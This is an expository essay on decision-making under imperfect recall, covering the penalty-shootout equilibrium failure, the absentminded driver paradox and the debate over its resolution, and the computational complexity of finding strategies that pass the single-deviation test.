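Suppose she picks each side with probability 1/2 at both choices and he jumps each way with probability 1/2. Her two choices match half the time, and he goes the wrong way in half of those cases. So she scores with probability 1/4, and her expected payoff is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × (−1) = 0.

Both players pass the single-deviation test. Whichever side the shooter picks at one choice, her other choice matches it half the time, so she still gets 0. The goalkeeper does equally well jumping either way. But if the shooter changed both choices and always shot left, she would score half the time and get 1. Mixing evenly is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

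No other pair of behavioural strategies is an equilibrium either. If the goalkeeper jumps right more often than left, her only best strategy is to pick left twice, and he should then always jump left. If he jumps left more often, the same argument applies with the sides reversed. If he jumps each way equally often, her only best strategies are to pick left twice or right twice, and he would do better by always jumping to that side.

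A much worse outcome, in which she always shoots left and he always jumps left, also passes the test. She never scores, so her payoff is −1. Changing either of her choices alone produces a mismatch, which also gives −1. No one-shot deviation therefore helps, although changing both choices would guarantee a goal.

Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, explain that an equilibrium can fail to exist because a player's behavioural strategy randomises separately at each information set, but under the definition of Nash equilibrium she can coordinate changes to her actions across sets. In the shoot-out, she can switch to "left twice", but she can't make a single random choice between "left twice" and "right twice".

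An equilibrium would exist if the shooter could toss one coin before the game and follow it at both choices. *Imperfect-Recall Games* rejects this solution for its own purposes because the coin would act as a form of memory. I agree, at least when the shooter is supposed to have forgotten which side she picked.

### Requiring only the single-deviation test

Another way to ensure that an equilibrium exists is to use a weaker definition. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, define several kinds of equilibrium in which a player may reconsider her immediate action but not her later ones. They prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of each kind. Their proof divides each player into agents who each move only once and so have nothing to forget. The new game therefore has perfect recall, and a standard existence argument applies. Without absentmindedness,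 the new game is the agent form.

Under perfect recall, the one-shot-deviation principle makes their version of sequential equilibrium pick out the same strategies as the original. But their weakest version doesn't match ordinary Nash equilibrium, because it applies the test only at information sets that play reaches.

They illustrate this with a player who can take 1 at once or continue to a second choice between 2 and 0. If she plans to take 0 at the second choice, taking 1 at once passes the test at the only information set she reaches, because continuing would give her 0. Before play, however, she would prefer to change both actions and get 2. Their version of sequential equilibrium rules out this plan because it also tests the second choice.

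In general, the agreement between a game and its agent form depends on perfect recall. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, a 1994 Virginia Tech dissertation, proves that a game and its agent form have the same perfect equilibria for all possible payoffs only if every player has perfect recall. Perfect equilibrium is a refinement of Nash equilibrium that allows for small mistakes.

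Lambert and colleagues say that their equilibria make sense only if players cannot control their later actions. That assumption is natural for an organisation whose members share a goal but cannot communicate, but less so for someone who can settle on a simple rule in advance and stick to it. For players who can commit in this way, Lambert and colleagues suggest using the traditional equilibrium concepts and allowing a player to randomise over whole plans before the game starts.

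The choice can also affect what other players do. In a game from Hillas and Kvasov, player 1 either takes a payoff of 2 or lets player 2 make two choices, the second without remembering the first. Player 2's choices can match in a good way, which gives each player 4, or in a bad way, which gives each player 1. If they don't match, both players get nothing.

If player 2 plans to coordinate badly, changing only one action doesn't help player 2, and player 1 does best to take the 2. This pair of strategies therefore passes the single-deviation test. But if player 2 can choose both actions together, only the good plan is reasonable, and player 1 should let the game continue.

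## Checking a driver who cannot tell whether she has already passed an exit

The one-shot-deviation test is ambiguous when a player is absentminded. A one-shot deviation changes the action at one information set, but if play passes through that set twice, the change could apply to one visit or to both. Piccione and Rubinstein used the example of an absentminded driver to show how much the distinction matters.

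The driver is planning her trip home on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to her, and the second leads home, worth 4. If she passes both, she spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at each one she cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. They therefore form a single information set, and her strategy is a single number *p*, the probability that she continues at an exit.

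She gets home by continuing once and then exiting, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and she reaches the motel with probability *p*². In the bar, her expected payoff is

U(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

Always exiting gives her 0 and always continuing gives her 1. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives her 1.25 on average, and the best plan, continuing with probability *p* = 2/3 at each exit, gives her 4/3.

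Only an absentminded player can gain by randomising in this way. For anyone else, the expected payoff of a mix is an average of the pure actions' payoffs, so it cannot exceed the best of them. The driver uses the same *p* at both exits, so her expected payoff includes a *p*² term, and a mix can do better than either pure action.

### What she believes at an exit

Suppose the driver makes the trip 300 times with *p* = 2/3. She reaches the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so three-fifths of her visits are to the first. Piccione and Rubinstein use this frequency as her belief that she is at the first exit. For any *p*, that belief is 1/(1 + *p*).

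Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that divides the probability of each trip equally among the exits on it. With *p* = 2/3, a third of her trips end at the first exit, and the probability of the other two-thirds is split equally between the two exits, so she gives the first exit a probability of 2/3 instead of 0.6. They do not rule this out, but they show that it can lead a player into bad bets. In their example, a fair coin decides whether she visits an information set once or twice. Under the equal-division rule, she gives each case probability 1/2, so on every visit she accepts a bet that wins $1.10 if there is one visit and loses $1 if there are two. Half the time she wins $1.10, and half the time she bets twice and loses $2. Under the frequency rule, she gives the one-visit case probability 1/3 and declines the bet.

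### Changing one exit or both

Suppose the driver comes to an exit, having planned *p* = 2/3, and can choose a new probability *q* of continuing, both here and at any later exit. If this is the first exit, *q* is worth 4*q* − 3*q*², as it was in the bar. If it is the second, *q* is worth *q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*. Her expected payoff is therefore

0.6 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*q*).

This is highest at *q* = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if she keeps to her plan. She wants to abandon the best plan even though her tastes have not changed and she always knew she would come to an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

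She would not be content with 1/3 either. Under that plan, she would believe she was at the first exit with probability 3/4, and would now prefer 1/2. In general, a driver who planned *p* prefers (4 − 3*p*)/6. This equals *p* only at 4/9, so 4/9 is the only plan she would not revise in this way. Its expected payoff at the bar is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 from the best plan.

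Now suppose she can change only what she does at the exit in front of her, and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at any later one. If she exits, her expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If she continues, her expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 if she is at the first exit and 1 if she is at the second, which averages to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two actions are equally good, so she has no reason to depart from her plan.

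This makes *p* = 2/3 a **modified multiselves equilibrium**, a strategy that passes the single-deviation test at every information set it reaches, with each visit counting as a separate choice. It is the only one in this game, because she would do strictly better by continuing if she planned a lower *p* and by exiting if she planned a higher one. The result depends on the frequency rule. With the equal-division belief of 2/3, continuing would give her 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so the best plan would fail the test.

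### The dispute over what she controls

*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) argues that there is no paradox, because only the second calculation is correct. At either exit, the driver can decide only what to do there. She also knows that she reasons the same way at both exits. She can coordinate the two choices only in the bar.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reaches the same strategy by replacing the driver with two agents who share her payoffs. Chance decides which agent would act at the first exit and which at the second, so neither moves twice and neither is absentminded. In the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3.

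The two-agent game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always continues and the other always exits. Half the time the continuing agent comes first and they get home, so the expected payoff is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, point out that the original driver can't achieve this because she would have to behave differently at two exits she cannot tell apart. They also doubt that anyone would think of herself as two selves, each taking the other's behaviour as given.

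Joseph Halpern, also writing in 1997, keeps a single driver but lets her replan only on her first visit to the information set. She can then be certain that she is at the first exit, where her prospects are the same as they were in the bar, so 2/3 remains optimal. One justification for this certainty is that if she wanted to change her plan, she would have done so at the first opportunity. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that if she can infer something from wanting to change her plan, she should also be able to infer something from not wanting to, since a driver who is happy with her plan may well be at the second exit.

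Battigalli's constrained time consistency also selects 2/3, because the driver's plan can take her to the second exit and she therefore cannot revise what she does there.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept that each proposal removes the conflict, but not that any of them is the only correct reading of the game. Aumann and his co-authors had objected that the driver would need a "mysterious psychic process" to control her action at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what equally mysterious process makes her treat a change of action as a one-off, when she will face identical circumstances later. They find both assumptions somewhat appealing and think the game tree does not determine which is right.

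Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, press the same objection. The two "agents" are one person at different times, with the same reasoning and the same resources, so if one of them changed her mind, the other probably would too. Their own model combines the three possible destinations with two time periods. When the driver sees an exit, she rules out one of the six combinations, the one in which she has already left the highway. Her expected payoff from continuing with probability *p* at every exit is then

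(8*p* − 6*p*²) / (1 + *p*),

which is highest at *p* = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. She still gives the first exit probability 1/(1 + *p*), but this belief now changes with the *p* she is considering. In the calculation that led to 4/9, it stayed fixed at the value implied by her earlier plan.

Milano and Perea support their answer with an argument about bets. Suppose the driver plans *p* = 2/3, so in the bar she has a 2/3 chance of getting past the first exit. They prove that she is safe from a certain kind of guaranteed loss only if her odds of getting past the first exit double when she sees an exit, which raises the probability to 4/5. If she kept the probability at 2/3, she would accept a bet in the bar that pays 3 if she gets past the first exit and costs 5 if she doesn't. At each exit, she would also accept a bet that costs 2 if she gets past the first exit and pays 4.50 if she doesn't.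 She would lose 1 overall if she got past, because she would make the second bet twice, and 0.50 if she didn't.

This is a good argument for the belief, but it is not a reason to prefer 0.53 to 2/3. A driver who follows Aumann and his co-authors assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first exit and 0.4 to being at the second, so her chance of getting past the first exit is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 4/5. She also avoids the guaranteed loss. Milano and Perea's betting argument also assumes that she cannot immediately control her bet at the other exit, whereas under their formula for *p* she chooses for both exits at once.

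Their formula equals 2U(*p*)/(1 + *p*), the payoff she expected in the bar multiplied by a factor that falls as *p* rises. It gives double weight to trips that reach both exits. Double weight is right for bets she makes at every exit, but she collects the payoff of each trip only once. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion piece by Aumann, Hart and Perry, illustrates such bets with *p* = 1/2 and a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the trip ends at the motel. In the bar, the chance of this is 1/4, so the ticket is a bad buy. At an exit, the chance is 1/3, so the ticket is a good buy, and someone who buys one at every exit gains $5 per trip on average.

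| What she may change at an exit | Her belief that it is the first exit | Surviving *p* | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exit and any later one | 1/(1 + *p*), fixed by her earlier plan | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Every exit | 1/(1 + *p*), changing with the new plan | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| This exit and any later one, on the first visit only | 1 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This exit only | 1/(1 + *p*), fixed by her earlier plan | 2/3 | 1.33 |

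### Why the best plan passes

It is no coincidence that the plan that is best in the bar also passes the single-deviation test. Suppose the driver raises *p* by a small amount ε at both exits. In the bar, her expected payoff changes by

U(*p* + ε) − U(*p*) = (4 − 6*p*)ε − 3ε².

The first term adds up the effects of changing her behaviour at each exit separately. The second is the extra effect of changing it at both, and it becomes negligible as ε shrinks. The slope of her payoff is therefore 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3.

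At an exit, continuing instead of exiting gains her 4 − 3*p* if the exit is the first and loses her 3 if it is the second. With the frequency belief, her expected gain is

[(4 − 3*p*) − 3*p*] / (1 + *p*) = (4 − 6*p*) / (1 + *p*).

The gain from a single deviation is the slope divided by the average number of exits she visits, so it is zero when the slope is zero.

The same relation holds in every finite one-player game, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) state in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. If the player makes an action slightly more likely on every visit to an information set that her strategy reaches, her ex ante payoff rises at a rate equal to the expected number of visits times the expected payoff from taking the action on one visit. If some action did better on a single visit than the ones she uses, she could raise her ex ante payoff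 by shifting a little probability to it. An ex ante optimal strategy allows no such improvement, so it must be a modified multiselves equilibrium, as Piccione and Rubinstein proved.

The theorem assumes that every decision point belongs to exactly one information set, so it does not cover a driver who recognises the first exit when she reaches it but, at the second, cannot tell which one she has reached. Board drops this assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a game in which an optimal strategy fails the test.

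### Why passing is not enough

A zero slope can also mark the bottom of a curve. Keep the same road, but let the first exit be worth 1, the second 0 and driving on 2. In the bar, the driver now expects

U(*p*) = (1 − *p*) + 2*p*² = 1 − *p* + 2*p*².

At an exit, exiting gives her 1/(1 + *p*) and continuing gives her 4*p*/(1 + *p*). Three plans pass the single-deviation test:

| Plan | Exiting now gives | Continuing now gives | Value in the bar |
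|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *p* = 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| *p* = 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

If she plans always to exit, she knows that any exit she sees is the first. Continuing there would only take her to the second exit, where she would leave with nothing, and she would have to continue at both exits to get 2. The plan *p* = 1/4 also passes the one-shot-deviation test, even though it is her worst plan.

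Tewolde and his co-authors show that the strategies that pass are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the ex ante payoff, which satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum when variables are bounded, as probabilities are. For the driver, *p* is such a point if the slope is zero there, if *p* = 0 and the slope is not positive, or if *p* = 1 and the slope is not negative. In the example, the slope is −1 + 4*p*, which is −1 at 0, zero at 1/4 and 3 at 1, so all three pass. Every maximum meets these conditions, but a minimum can meet them too.

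### Changing every visit together

Tewolde and colleagues also study a rival test in which the player changes her behaviour on every visit to an information set and leaves it unchanged at all other sets. The reasoning is that deciding to exit now is evidence that she makes the same decision whenever she faces the same situation. They pair this test with a belief about which path she is on, counting each path once however many times it passes through the set. This avoids the double counting behind 0.53.

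A strategy passes the rival test exactly when, at each information set, no other mix of actions would raise the ex ante payoff, given what the player does at the other sets. The driver has only one information set, so for her the test is the same as ex ante optimality. With the original payoffs only *p* = 2/3 passes, and with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2 only *p* = 1 does.

With several information sets, the rival test can still miss improvements. In an example from Tewolde and co-authors, a player chooses left, centre or right at one information set, which she may visit twice, and X or Y at another. She gets 5 for choosing left, then right, then X, 1 for choosing right first and then Y, and 0 otherwise.

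- "Centre, X" gives her 0 but passes the single-deviation test, because the payoff of 5 requires two choices other than centre. The rival test rejects it, because an even mix of left and right on every visit would give her 1/2 × 1/2 × 5 = 1.25.
- "Right, Y" gives her 1 and passes both tests. To get 1.25, she would have to change her behaviour at both information sets.

The first case also shows that the rival test takes more work, because it must consider mixed actions as well as pure ones. When she plans X, always going left, always going centre and always going right each give her 0, so comparing pure actions would not reveal the gain. The single-deviation test needs only pure actions, even with absentmindedness, because she changes her action at one visit at a time.

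In general, every ex ante optimal strategy passes the rival test, and every strategy that passes the rival test also passes the single-deviation test. The rival test is therefore better at ruling out bad plans. But it is hard to describe as a test of a single deviation, because it changes several actions along the same path.

### Finding a good plan by computer

With perfect recall, a computer can find an optimal one-player strategy in time that grows only moderately with the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether any strategy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Tewolde et al. show that this holds even for trees with one information set and at most three moves on any path.

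In games like the driver's, finding a strategy that approximately passes the single-deviation test is complete for the complexity class CLS, or continuous local search. This result applies when a computer can easily calculate a minimum for how often a strategy visits any information set it reaches. A computer can solve problems in CLS by making small improvements until none is left, though this may take very many steps. These problems cannot be NP-hard unless NP and co-NP are the same class, and most theorists believe they are different. If the player also wants a good payoff, however, the problem is NP-hard again, because she must decide whether any passing strategy reaches a given payoff.

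Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested how these limits affect practice, using 61 problems, some with millions of decision points. One family of problems resembles Battleship, except that the player forgets which of her shots missed. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees an optimal answer when it finishes, finished on only 17 of the problems. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the strategy in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, found an approximately passing strategy on 44.

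Regret matching did better than gradient descent. It gives each action a probability in proportion to how much more the player would have gained so far by using it. One version reached a passing strategy on 55 problems, usually much faster than gradient descent, and its payoff matched the best that any method found on 43, compared with 27 for gradient descent. On a Battleship-like problem with 2.2 million nodes, basic regret matching finished in under two and a half hours with a payoff of 16.36, while gradient descent had reached only 16.20 at the four-hour limit. An adaptive gradient method, AMSGrad, finished on 60 problems, but the experimenters chose the best of 27 settings for it, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune.

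In the problems that the 2026 study reports in detail, the methods that search only for a strategy that passes the check reached the optimal payoff whenever Gurobi established it. Those problems were all small, and the same result is not guaranteed on larger ones. The study also constructs a problem on which gradient descent and regret matching both settle on a strategy that passes the check but is arbitrarily worse than the best one.
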